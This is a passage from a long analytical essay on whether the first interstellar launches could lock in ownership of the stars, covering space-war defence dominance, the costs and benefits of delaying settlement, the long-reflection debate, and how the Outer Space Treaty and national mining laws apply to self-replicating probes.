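The most detailed argument that war in space favours defenders is AI researcher Beren Millidge's essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). Millidge considers a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda in which each side controls its whole galaxy and neither can break known physical laws. Millidge concludes that an attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than a prepared defender, and would probably lose more in the war than it could gain by settling the ruins.

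Rob Wiblin, presenting the analysis in a video for 80,000 Hours, considers three kinds of weapon. Lasers give no warning. Dyson swarms across a galaxy, firing together, might deliver 10^35 watts to a planet-sized target, enough to blow Earth apart in about a millisecond. (Wiblin says microseconds, but his own figures imply longer.) But an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes as long again to arrive. The attacker can hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but can't predict where habitats that keep changing course will be.

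Projectiles travelling close to light speed can steer to follow a moving target, but the defender has time to respond. At 90% of light speed, a projectile from Andromeda arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender only has to deflect it. Making it miss by the radius of the Earth takes a sideways change in velocity of 0.2 metres a second a year before impact, or 1.8 kilometres a second an hour before.

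Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints Millidge's argument that invasion fleets do worst because the ships must carry their own braking fuel and, while braking, point their exhaust at the enemy for what may be thousands of years. Magnetic sails would save fuel, but the drag on them would also give off radiation.

All this assumes that the defenders have prepared. Wiblin's ideal civilisation takes its stars apart for fuel and scatters billions of habitats on random orbits, so that attacking it would be, in Millidge's phrase, "like trying to punch holes in a fog". This arrangement is somewhat less energy-efficient than a Dyson swarm, but a swarm has to stay around its star, where any enemy can find it.

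### Why nearby stars may be harder to hold

MacAskill's argument is about star systems, many of which would have neighbours a few light years away. Much of the defender's advantage in the intergalactic war Millidge describes comes from distances hundreds of thousands of times greater. Across ten light years, a projectile at 90% of light speed gives at most 13 months' warning, and one at 99% gives at most 37 days. A laser beam would strike only 20 years after the light used to aim it left the target. Defence might still take fewer resources than attack at that range, but a result for neighbouring galaxies doesn't show that it would.

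*Colder War*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, stresses that a solar system's defenders may see craft at such speeds too late. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman argues that advances in weapons, mobility and surveillance already favour attackers around Earth. Satellites are very different from fortified stars, but the comparison suggests that space doesn't favour defence everywhere, and that where it does, much of the advantage comes from distance.

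New settlements are the easiest targets. Millidge makes an exception for young civilisations, which a first strike could destroy using few resources. A colony that began as a 30-gram replicator would be very young. If it grew as fast as the Mercury project, it would take three decades to complete its swarm, and a rival that arrived before then would find a mining operation with few defences.

An attacker might also avoid open war by secretly sending replicators into the defender's territory. Armstrong and Sandberg think that small probes could arrive discreetly because their braking would be brief and hard to notice. Wiblin calls infiltration close to the attacker's ideal, but trusts a galaxy-wide monitoring system to find the intruders. The system would have to work almost perfectly, even while the attacker bombarded its sensors.

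In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people keep telling him they are confident that space warfare is defence-dominant, and his response is "Wow". He says he is no expert on the physics, so his surprise is mainly a warning against overconfidence. He worries about "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. Peaceful owners can ignore locusts if defence takes few resources. Otherwise, they must keep building weapons to match an opponent who enjoys building them and has no reason to accept a treaty.

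### Weapons that destroy without capturing

A star that is hard to capture can still be easy to ruin with lasers or fast projectiles. These weapons may be useless for conquest, since they wreck what the attacker wanted, but they would be useful to an extortionist or to someone who hated the owner. Millidge allows for ideological wars of the latter kind. As for extortion, an owner who can defeat any invasion might still hand over half its stars to an enemy that could credibly threaten to destroy them all, and then the starting distribution would not last.

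Some conceivable weapons would not need aiming. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Jordan Stone says that nearly all the galaxy-scale dangers on Stone's list either spread by themselves or have infinite range. The extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether it can happen or whether anyone could trigger it. If someone could, distance and fortifications would protect no one in its path, and one reckless owner would endanger all the others.

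### What lock-in would require

Under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, the first launch would lock in ownership of the stars only if it greatly reduced the number of likely long-run outcomes. That would happen only under fairly demanding conditions.

1. **Nobody overtakes.** Either the first probes travel at nearly the highest speed anyone will ever achieve, or their owner can stop later launches.
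2. **The colonies survive their early years.** They need time to build defences before a serious rival arrives.
3. **Defence stays cheap.** This has to remain true between neighbouring stars as well as between galaxies, and against enemies who would be content to destroy.
4. **The colonies stay loyal.** An owner gains little from a star whose machines have stopped obeying.

The fourth condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. Wiley compares the roughly 100 billion copyings needed to fill the Galaxy with the 10^16 cell divisions in a human lifetime, and expects engineers to control errors better than evolution has. The comparison is not very reassuring, because many people get cancer. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights help more, because only two or three generations of probes would separate any colony from home, compared with about 1,000 in Barlow's scheme. Barlow also proposes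 that the nearest colonies ask Earth every century whether to continue, and stop building probes after 1,000 years without approval.

The first condition looks hardest to meet if several powers have comparable industry and one starts a few years early. It becomes easy if one power already controls the Sun or all the launchers.

Ownership could also become locked in without a single winner. If several powers launched within a few decades of one another and stars proved easy to defend, the resulting division of territory might last as long as a single empire would. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in separately, as a state in which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt others. Ownership of the stars could therefore be fixed while their use remained open, if the owners held different values and were free to change them.

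## Weighing what delay costs against what it buys

If the first launches could determine who owns the stars, delaying them might be very valuable. But delay also wastes resources, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, and cosmic expansion permanently carries galaxies out of reach.

### The price of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom assumed that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could then run 10^38 minds at once, so a century's delay loses about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 every second. Even if only biological humans count, with ten billion living around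 each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

Although delaying settlement loses some of its value, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything people do now might bring settlement forward by only years or decades. A disaster that prevented settlement would lose all of that value. He calculates that cutting the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

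The argument assumes that value adds up across people and that later lives count about as much as earlier ones. Someone who discounted the future at 1% a year would value the same outcome 63% less if it came a century later. Bostrom says his argument still holds with some discounting, but at that rate distant galaxies would be worth almost nothing even without a delay.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives the loss as a share of the whole, about one part in five billion a year. He explains the physics in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Light leaving Earth now could eventually reach anything currently within 16.5 billion light years. This radius shrinks by about one light year every year, and volume depends on the cube of the radius, so

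yearly loss = 3 ÷ (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion

which Ord rounds to five billion. That is about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. (MacAskill and Moorhouse count half as many galaxies, but the share lost doesn't depend on the count.) Slower probes can reach a smaller region that also shrinks more slowly, so the proportion is nearly the same at any speed above 2% of the speed of light.

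| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | As odds | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 1 in 50 million | 300 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1 in 500,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 | 3 million |

These figures leave out the starlight wasted during the delay. Ord replies that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass as energy. The lost starlight would therefore matter little to a civilisation that could use black holes this way, but more to one that relied on solar collectors. The Sun has about five billion years of fuel left, so each year of waiting wastes about a five-billionth of the remaining fuel in stars like it.

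Ord also assumes that dark energy, which accelerates cosmic expansion, keeps a constant density. If its density grew, expansion could eventually tear galaxies apart, and a patient civilisation would have much less time. If it faded fast enough, a civilisation could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. Ord wrote in 2021 that the evidence fitted a constant density but could not yet exclude the alternatives.

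### When a ban breaks even

Let G be the expected gain from a ban lasting T years and H the expected harm that the ban itself does, both as shares of what the future would otherwise be worth. The ban pays if

G > T ÷ (5 × 10^9) + H

To be worthwhile, a 10,000-year ban therefore has to improve the future by more than one part in 500,000, plus enough to offset the harm the ban itself causes. Ord makes the same comparison for a single year's delay, which is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what civilisation achieves in each galaxy, by one part in five billion.

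He says the same of faster spacecraft. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed would enlarge the reachable volume by nearly 3%, enough to make up for a wait of more than 100 million years. But people who launched early could still send faster probes later, so faster spacecraft are a reason not to hurry but only a weak reason to forbid launches.

Delay loses so little by this measure that H matters far more than T. Suppose a hundred-year ban had a 1-in-50-million chance of becoming permanent, and that a permanent ban would lose nearly everything beyond the solar system. The expected loss from that small chance would equal the loss from the whole century of waiting. Ord's figure does show that lost galaxies are a poor reason to reject a ban lasting decades or centuries, but it can't show that a ban is worthwhile, because nobody can estimate political risks to anything like that precision.

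### Time to think and time to bargain

The long reflection is the most ambitious use anyone has suggested for the time gained by delay. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which raises the possibility of spending tens of thousands of years on the reflection before deciding whether to spread to the stars. In Ord's proposal, humanity would first reduce existential risk and keep it low, then reflect, and only then try to achieve its potential. He suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years.

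The case for delay rests on moral uncertainty. If people might be badly wrong about what matters, they should find out before doing something irreversible on a cosmic scale. Waiting can be justified even if it is unlikely to help. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that settlers would leave with values bad enough to halve what the future is worth, and that reflection would prevent one in a hundred of those mistakes. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one part in 2,000 of the future's value, which would outweigh the loss from up to 2.5 million years of delay if the ban itself did no harm.

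Reflection might take far less time than that. *For A Deep Reflection* calls the core idea modest and argues that AI systems are likely to become much better at making decisions, so the largest decisions should wait until they do. If that is right, most of the benefit might come within decades, and a ban lasting thousands of years would add political danger but little extra wisdom. More time also doesn't guarantee better answers. A reader commenting on an essay by the economist Robin Hanson warned that the ideas that spread most effectively might come to dominate a long reflection.

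Bargaining has a clearer deadline, since settlers are hard to bargain with once they have left. By Ord's figures, a probe could travel beyond 8.2 billion light years, half the greatest distance now reachable, but no signal from there could ever get home. Seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that distance. Nobody on Earth could renegotiate with settlers there, so they would have to take any agreement with them.

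Bargaining early also helps because nobody yet knows who will win. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of taking everything. A power that cares only about total territory expects half either way, so a fair agreement spares it only the losses from racing. A power that could get most of what it wants from a small share has much more to gain from a guaranteed half. Once one power is clearly ahead, it has less reason to accept an even split. Thirty years of negotiation would put about one part in 170 million of the reachable universe out of reach, but a ban would have to prevent a race for that whole time.

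### Risks that multiply with settlements

Spreading out protects a civilisation from local disasters, but it also creates more independent groups that could cause a disaster large enough to reach everyone. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) lists ten dangers that might end a galactic civilisation, including hostile self-replicating probes, vacuum decay, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

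If each of N settled star systems has a chance p of causing such a disaster in a given century, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a trillion, ten settled systems would face a risk of one in 100 billion each century. A hundred billion systems, roughly the whole Galaxy, would face a risk of nearly 10% each century, and a 50% chance that somebody would trigger the disaster within 700 years.

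Stone concludes that the disaster is effectively certain given enough time, but that follows only if the risk stays high enough. If a 10% risk in the first century halved in every later one, there would be about an 81% chance that the disaster never happened. The conclusion also depends heavily on whether such weapons are possible. Stone guesses that self-replicating machines are certainly possible and have a 75% chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation. Stone thinks vacuum decay would certainly end one, but has only a 50% chance of being possible.

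One of the takeaways Stone invites readers to dispute is a ban on interstellar travel until somebody has solved both these risks and the problem of governing a galaxy. This goes further than Stone's position in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. The government Stone has in mind would spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every route to disaster, watch every activity that might lead to one, and have the power to intervene. Nobody could overthrow it. Stone admits that this sounds like God and has "very authoritarian vibes".

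The argument gives a good reason to agree on rules before settlers become independent, since distance makes later control much harder. But Stone's full requirements may be impossible to meet, and a ban that lasted until they were met might never end. Stone thinks one early departure would probably not ruin the chance to set rules, because faster ships could catch up.

### Preventing suffering

In *The Case Against The Stars*, written as part of an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, Peppiatt worries about futures in which settlement succeeds. Settlers might take factory farming to new worlds, or spread wild animal life by seeding planets with microbes and building biospheres. Totalitarian governments could entrench themselves in distant colonies. Digital minds could suffer in enormous numbers, particularly if civilisations competing at the frontier had no reason to care about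 them.

The book's precautionary argument applies to any action that meets four conditions:

1. It is effectively irreversible.
2. It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophic harm.
3. Nobody can reliably prevent that harm under present conditions.
4. People can postpone the action without giving up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt argues that starting irreversible settlement meets all four conditions, so nobody should do it now. Ord's figures support the fourth condition if everyone waits, because a century's delay loses so little. But a country that waited alone might lose its chance to influence what happened if a less careful rival launched, and the figures don't support the condition in that case. The argument therefore works better for a ban that binds everyone than for voluntary restraint.

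The third condition is harder to use because someone has to decide when safeguards are reliable enough, and a very cautious judge could always ask for more evidence. Critics might also apply the four conditions to the ban itself, which could be irreversible and catastrophic if its enforcer became tyrannical.

People who give great weight to suffering may reject the break-even calculation because it treats each lost galaxy as a bad outcome, which assumes that settlement would do more good than harm. Anyone who expects the opposite should count the loss as a benefit and prefer a permanent ban. They could support a temporary ban alongside people who only want time to negotiate, but the two groups would disagree about when to lift it.

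### Would reflection turn into stagnation?

Hanson (2021) argues against the long reflection in *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He says that many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a "world government". People would also get used to a static society and come to believe that society should be static. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto ending it, so the regime might last forever.

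In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant replied that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another answered that reversibility depends on how much effort and resources people can spend, and that with enough of both, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. That is a fair point about most social change, but it is less persuasive about a fast interstellar probe, which nobody can call back however much they spend.

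An expansion ban is also much narrower than the reflection Hanson attacks, because it would stop one kind of activity and leave people free to change their laws, technology and values. Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to give people longer to consider especially important actions. A fifty-year ban fits that description, unlike a million-year ban, though his warning about vetoes applies to both.

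Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that a long reflection could work even if people agreed to it. He questions whether anyone could reduce existential risk far enough without first making momentous decisions, and whether people would sacrifice their own interests for 10,000 years. He also thinks that moral philosophy can't progress in isolation and that there may be no single best future to discover. Finally, he asks why people who could spend 10,000 years on philosophy together would ever want to stop.

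Ord's proposal is less demanding, since it requires only that people be confident in the broad shape of their aims before each irreversible step. A ban meant to settle claims could require even less, because countries with different philosophies can agree on a boundary, as they often have on Earth, and still disagree about how to live on either side of it.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a related worry, that limiting physical progress could damage people's reasoning and capacity for moral progress. A ban that applied only beyond the solar system would at first leave enormous room for growth. But if energy use doubled every year, it would reach the limit of the Sun's total output less than halfway through a century-long ban. Civilisation could still make better use of that energy, but the longer the ban lasted, the more civilisation would resemble the static world that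 Hanson fears.

### The danger of staying around one star

Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that if most dangers are local, staying in one place to think would make them worse. This objection carries more weight than the astronomical waste argument. If staying in one system adds a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each century, the expected loss over 10,000 years is one part in 10,000. That is 50 times Ord's figure for the galaxies that move out of reach, which comes to one part in 500,000 over the same period.

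How much safety people would lose by delaying interstellar settlement depends on which dangers another star would protect them from. Settlements elsewhere in the solar system could survive an asteroid impact, a volcanic winter or a nuclear war on Earth, and a ban that applied only beyond the solar system would permit them. Stone sees little reason to hurry even these settlements, because almost none of these disasters would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. A few dangers, such as nearby stellar explosions, extreme solar flares and accidents in engineering the Sun, could affect the whole solar system. Stone expects an advanced civilisation to predict some of these and shield itself. War between powers with Dyson swarms is harder to dismiss, and an interstellar refuge might survive it.

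But a refuge could also become another combatant. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney, a political scientist, argues that expansion into space is itself an existential risk. He and the forum participant could both be right about different periods. The first few distant settlements might protect against local disasters, and the risks they add might outweigh that protection only once there were many more. That would favour a ban that allows a few closely supervised refuges, although a self-replicating refuge might not stay small.

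### Rivals from elsewhere

We would lose more by delaying if other civilisations were also expanding. Hanson's essay *Humans Are Early* (2021) begins an argument for expecting them. Humans seem to have arrived earlier than one would expect for advanced life, given the rate at which the universe makes stars and how long stars last. Hanson, Martin, McCarter and Paulson offer an explanation in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). "Loud" civilisations expand and transform the regions they take, so species like ours can arise only before those regions fill up. On this account, other civilisations will take much of the territory that Ord counts as reachable.

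Waiting would then move the border. Suppose rival civilisations lie in every direction, everyone expands at nearly the speed of light, and our expansion would meet theirs at a distance of L light years. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a delay of T years brings the border T/2 light years closer, so

share lost ≈ 3T ÷ 2L

If L is one billion light years, a year's delay loses one part in 670 million of what we would otherwise get, about 7.5 times Ord's rate. A 10,000-year ban would lose one part in 67,000. The loss becomes serious only if the rivals are much closer. If L were 10 million light years, the same ban would lose 0.15%.

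Nobody has seen such a rival, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding towards us at half the speed of light would already have come halfway by the time we could first see it. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting would mean some limit on our own expansion. A sighting would be a good reason to reconsider a ban. Without a sighting, the possibility of aliens is a reason to avoid delays of millions of years, but it has little bearing on a ban of a century.

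If rivals take resources, that may not be a loss from an impartial point of view, since their lives could be as worthwhile as ours. Stone, however, thinks that alien civilisations would almost certainly cause one of the galaxy-ending disasters, whatever humanity did. That would shorten the future, so a delay would use up a larger share of it. If civilisation could expect only a million more years, a 10,000-year ban would take up 1% of them.

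### People alive now

Most of the value in these calculations belongs to people who don't exist yet. Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Speed then matters much more, because people alive today will benefit only if they live long enough. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe caused by haste.

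Such people would probably lose little for some time under a ban limited to interstellar travel. An equal share of the Sun's output for each person alive would be more than 2,000 times the power humanity uses today. Medical research could also continue, and it would do more for them than a claim on another galaxy. Bostrom points out that advanced technology might find new ways to turn resources into longer and richer lives, so even a share of the Sun's output might not satisfy everyone forever.

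A ban that also stopped industry within the solar system would be far harder to justify to them. It could hold back energy, computing and perhaps medicine that they would live to use. Ord's five-billionth would not measure those losses. The ban's supporters would have to show that it prevented a real danger that whoever got to the Sun first would dominate everyone else.

### Powers that close options

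Enforcing a ban may require powers that close off the options the ban is meant to keep open. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection* says more generally that making civilisation safe enough to reflect may take large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and human enhancement, which are the decisions that reflection was supposed to inform. The entry suggests that safety and keeping options open may therefore trade off against each other throughout, so that planning a separate stage for each makes little sense.

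Ord shares some of the concern, warning that a world government with a single point of control could produce global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He would prefer only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A ban on certain launches could be such a rule, but it would need an enforcer, and whoever could stop every launch might also be able to decide who eventually got to go.

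Suppose the enforcer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroyed all the value of the future. By the break-even calculation, the expected harm would equal that of five million years of delay. Avoiding an enforcer that nobody could remove would therefore be worth a much slower negotiation, or even a few illegal launches of slow probes that others could later overtake.

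## Establishing what space law already forbids

If existing law already stopped a first mover from keeping what it seized, governments would have less to negotiate and might need a less powerful enforcer. The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) reports that the treaty has 115 parties, including every country that can launch spacecraft. The treaty clearly forbids countries from claiming the Moon, an asteroid or a star as territory, but it doesn't clearly forbid companies from using them up, and it has no rule against launching self-replicating probes.

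### The treaty, article by article

Article I makes space "free for exploration and use by all States" and guarantees free access to every part of a celestial body. Countries can agree to give up this freedom by banning expansion, but a country that refused to join the ban could argue that it was only exercising a treaty right. The article also requires that countries use space for everyone's benefit, but Haqq-Misra reports that legal scholars generally don't think this obliges spacefaring countries to hand over technology or money.

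Article II is the part of the Outer Space Treaty that comes closest to banning races to claim space. It prohibits "national appropriation" of space by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". A country therefore gains no territory by arriving first, staying or building. But the treaty never defines "appropriation" or "celestial bodies", and Article II doesn't mention companies or resources.

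Article IV bars nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military bases from celestial bodies. It doesn't bar conventional weapons from orbit. Deploying the interceptors that Stone and colleagues considered for keeping rivals out of space would therefore probably be legal, though using them might not be.

Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of them. The lawyer Brian Israel explains in *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* that the treaty doesn't bind companies directly, so national laws have to apply its rules to them. Article VI may be the treaty's most useful article for a ban, because every lawful private launch already needs a government's permission, and governments that agreed on a ban could refuse to give it. But the treaty leaves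 each government to decide what to permit, so a company could look for a lenient one. It might also launch from a country outside the treaty, though Haqq-Misra considers this unlikely and politically damaging.

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes launching countries liable for damage to other countries and their citizens. This does little to deter premature settlement, because a probe that takes over an empty star system damages nobody's property.

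Under Article VIII, a country keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the objects on its registry, and sending an object to space doesn't change who owns it. A country can't own the ground under its Moon base, but it governs the base and the people inside. If the base grew to cover the whole Moon, governing the base would be much the same as governing the Moon.

Article IX requires "due regard" for other countries' interests. A government that expects a planned activity to cause "potentially harmful interference" with other countries' activities must consult them first, but it doesn't need their consent. Most of the countries a ban is meant to protect have no mission to an asteroid and can't yet afford one, so they may have trouble showing that anyone is interfering with their activities there.

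Article XVI lets a country leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving written notice, which takes effect a year later. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury and build a Dyson swarm takes 31 years, so a country could start work, give notice in the tenth year and be out of the treaty about 20 years before the swarm was finished. Many international lawyers think the rule against national appropriation has also become customary law, which binds countries whether or not they belong to the treaty. If so, leaving would not make a territorial claim lawful. It is less clear whether a country that left would still have to license companies and consult other governments.

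### Who owns the asteroid?

Suppose a company with a government licence sends a 500-tonne replicator to an asteroid one kilometre across, weighing about a billion tonnes. The machine turns rock into copies of itself, and the copies do the same. After about 21 doublings, they have used up the asteroid. Neither the company nor its government ever claims it. Has anyone appropriated the asteroid?

Most lawyers think Article II prevents anyone, public or private, from owning a celestial body, according to The Space Review. Others argue that it doesn't cover companies, because it forbids only *national* appropriation and a company is not a nation. The majority has the better argument, because Article VI treats a company's work in space as a national activity, and a property title is worth little unless some government recognises and defends it. The literal reading would also let any government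 get round Article II by licensing a company to do the taking.

The other dispute is about material that someone has dug up, and here opinion leans the other way. Article II doesn't mention resources, and Article I allows countries to use space. By the usual analogy, a fishing crew owns its catch without owning the sea. In *Space Resources*, the International Institute of Space Law (IISL) accepts extraction as long as it respects the rule against national appropriation. Part of its argument is that carrying enough water, oxygen and fuel from Earth to sustain people in space permanently would be prohibitively expensive.

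Opponents answer that mining a site necessarily keeps everyone else out, even if the miner calls it use. Ricky Lee makes this argument in the Canadian Bar Association's *Equity in the Space Frontier* and concludes that mineral extraction is "difficult, if not impossible" to justify under the treaty.

The replicator is a hard case for both sides. A fishing crew takes fish and leaves the sea, but this company takes material until no territory is left. If its machines doubled once a year, they would have used about an eighth of the asteroid after 18 years and all of it after 21, with no change in what they did each day. On the permissive reading, the company ends up owning every gram of an asteroid it was never allowed to own. On the restrictive reading, it broke the law much earlier, but the treaty gives no way to tell whether that happened with the first tonne, when a second company first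 found nowhere to land, or at some other point.

A ban should not adopt a definition quoted in The Space Review, which limits celestial bodies to natural objects that nobody can artificially move from their orbits. Under that definition, a small asteroid that a spacecraft could tow would be more like a loose rock than a place. The more powerful an actor became, the fewer objects the definition would protect from it. Someone able to take Mercury apart could argue that hardly anything in the solar system was still a celestial body. That argument might fail anyway, because Article II covers all of outer space, not only celestial bodies.

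Article VIII's sentence about ownership explicitly includes objects "constructed on a celestial body", but its sentence about jurisdiction mentions only launched objects on a country's registry. A probe built on an asteroid from local iron was never launched from Earth, so it is uncertain which country, if any, has jurisdiction over it. Article VIII also doesn't show that the company owns the iron, because it only preserves ownership that already exists, and whether the company acquired any is in dispute.

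### The same probe at another star

If one of the copies leaves for a star ten light years away and starts again there, the legal position is almost the same. The treaty's drafters gave little thought to interstellar travel, but they set no outer limit on Articles I and II, and Haqq-Misra concludes that both apply in other star systems as they do in ours. A mission could use local material, but neither discovering the system nor arriving first would justify keeping others out.

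Other countries would still have a right of free access, but in practice they would need a decade or more to exercise it, and they might find the system well defended. Supervision would hardly work, because news of a violation would take ten years to reach Earth and an order to stop would take another ten to get back. Industry that doubled every year would grow a millionfold in those twenty years. "Continuing supervision" would have to consist mostly of instructions built into the probe before it left.

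The treaty could therefore deny the company ownership forever without removing it from the star. Being denied ownership would matter if the company needed others to buy its goods or respect its title, but a self-sufficient company that could easily defend itself would need neither.

### What governments have allowed

The United States (2015), Luxembourg (2017), the United Arab Emirates (2019) and Japan (2021) passed laws allowing companies to own the space resources they extract. The American law entitles citizens to possess, use and sell the resources they obtain, and states that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. It sets no limit on how much one company may take, so it does not obviously prevent a company's self-replicating machines from consuming an entire asteroid. Italy added a comprehensive space law in June 2025. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a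 New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* counts it as part of a new generation of national rules on commercial mining.

The American law may grant companies fewer rights than they assume. In a law-journal note, Durrani points out that it could merely confirm ownership of resources someone has already obtained, leaving open the rules for obtaining them. Durrani argues that the broader, more commonly accepted reading conflicts with the treaty's anti-imperial policy. If the narrow reading is right, the United States could join a ban without taking away a right Congress had granted. Companies that had invested based on the broader reading would presumably go to court.

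The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched in 2020, apply the same approach internationally. They are non-binding principles for cooperation on the Moon and beyond. In Section 10, the signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Can National Laws on Space Resources Serve as Evidence* (2022). The accords had 21 signatories at that time and 55 by June 2025, according to Space4Peace's *Moon mining is getting closer to reality*. Russia has refused to join because it considers the accords too centred on the United States. China has not joined either, and a 2011 American law restricts cooperation with it.

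The word "inherently" in Section 10 matters a great deal to a ban, because it lets a signatory accept ordinary mining and still maintain that some extraction, perhaps consuming an entire asteroid, constitutes appropriation. Space4Peace omits the word and reports that under Section 10 exploitation does not constitute appropriation.

The accords also provide for safety zones, which are temporary areas around an operation where others are expected to give notice and coordinate before they enter. These make sense for a mine on the Moon, where a nearby landing could spray the equipment with dust. On an asteroid one kilometre across, even a modest zone would cover the whole object. A zone is supposed to end when the operation does, but the replicator's operation continues until it has no more objects to visit.

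These laws and accords could gradually change what the treaty permits. A widespread practice becomes customary law if countries follow it because they believe the law allows or requires it, but objections from other countries count against it, and there are still plenty. The National Space Society (NSS) reported in 2025 that some members argued at that year's session of the UN space committee that national mining laws violate Article II, while others defended them. The European Society of International Law (ESIL), in *Space Mining in Practice*, calls the legality of space mining "highly controversial" among governments and experts. Most space lawyers and the countries planning to mine may favour extraction, but IISL overstates the agreement among governments when it suggests that a consensus in favour seems to have emerged.

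### The UN's draft principles

A working group under the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is the main body trying to settle these arguments. Its five-year plan, set out in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, requires it to finish recommended principles in 2027. The committee would have to approve them by consensus, and the UN General Assembly might then adopt them.

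The July 2025 *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, separated the points of general agreement from the disputed ones. The group broadly accepted that mining must not amount to national appropriation, but disagreed about adding the Artemis Accords' statement that extraction isn't inherently appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the clause was still in dispute that October.

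Several other passages in the July 2025 draft bear directly on a race for the solar system:

- One disputed clause would have countries avoid "the destruction of a celestial body" that contains resources. This would probably make the replicator's project illegitimate, though the principles would not be binding.
- A bracketed phrase would exclude solar energy from the definition of space resources. The builders of a Dyson swarm would then have to follow the principles when they mined material for the collectors, but not when they captured the sunlight.
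- Countries would have to give due regard to those that can't yet mine in space but may want to later. This was among the points of general agreement, and it would fill part of the gap in Article IX.
- The disputed part listed the registration of objects built in space from local material as a possible subject for later work. Without such a rule, a probe's descendants may belong to no country's registry.

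In April 2026 the chair told the committee's Legal Subcommittee that a consolidated draft would follow by early September, with up to six further meetings before the subcommittee's next session (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, automatic transcript). The group published that draft around the time of its meeting on 24 September. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the chair had chosen among the earlier alternatives, merged them or removed them, but governments could still change the text. The principles were therefore still a non-binding draft under negotiation in late 2026.

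Consensus by 2027 will be difficult. The Orange County Bar Association's *Lunar Space Resource Utilization* (2025) doubts that the major spacefaring countries will accept a text like the Moon Agreement, a 1979 treaty that few countries have joined. Secure World Foundation reports that in 2026 the committee could not agree on whether to use the term "developing countries", which the United States rejected and China wanted to keep. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation, apparently the American one, told the April session that "we do not need further legally binding agreements".

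Non-binding principles can still have influence. Israel compares this dispute with an earlier one over satellites that photograph other countries' territory, which divided governments along similar lines. After a decade of talks, the same committee produced principles that the General Assembly adopted unanimously. But those principles allowed the photography to continue. An expansion ban would ask the leading countries to stop, and a recommendation may be too weak for that.

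### "The Moon is ours"

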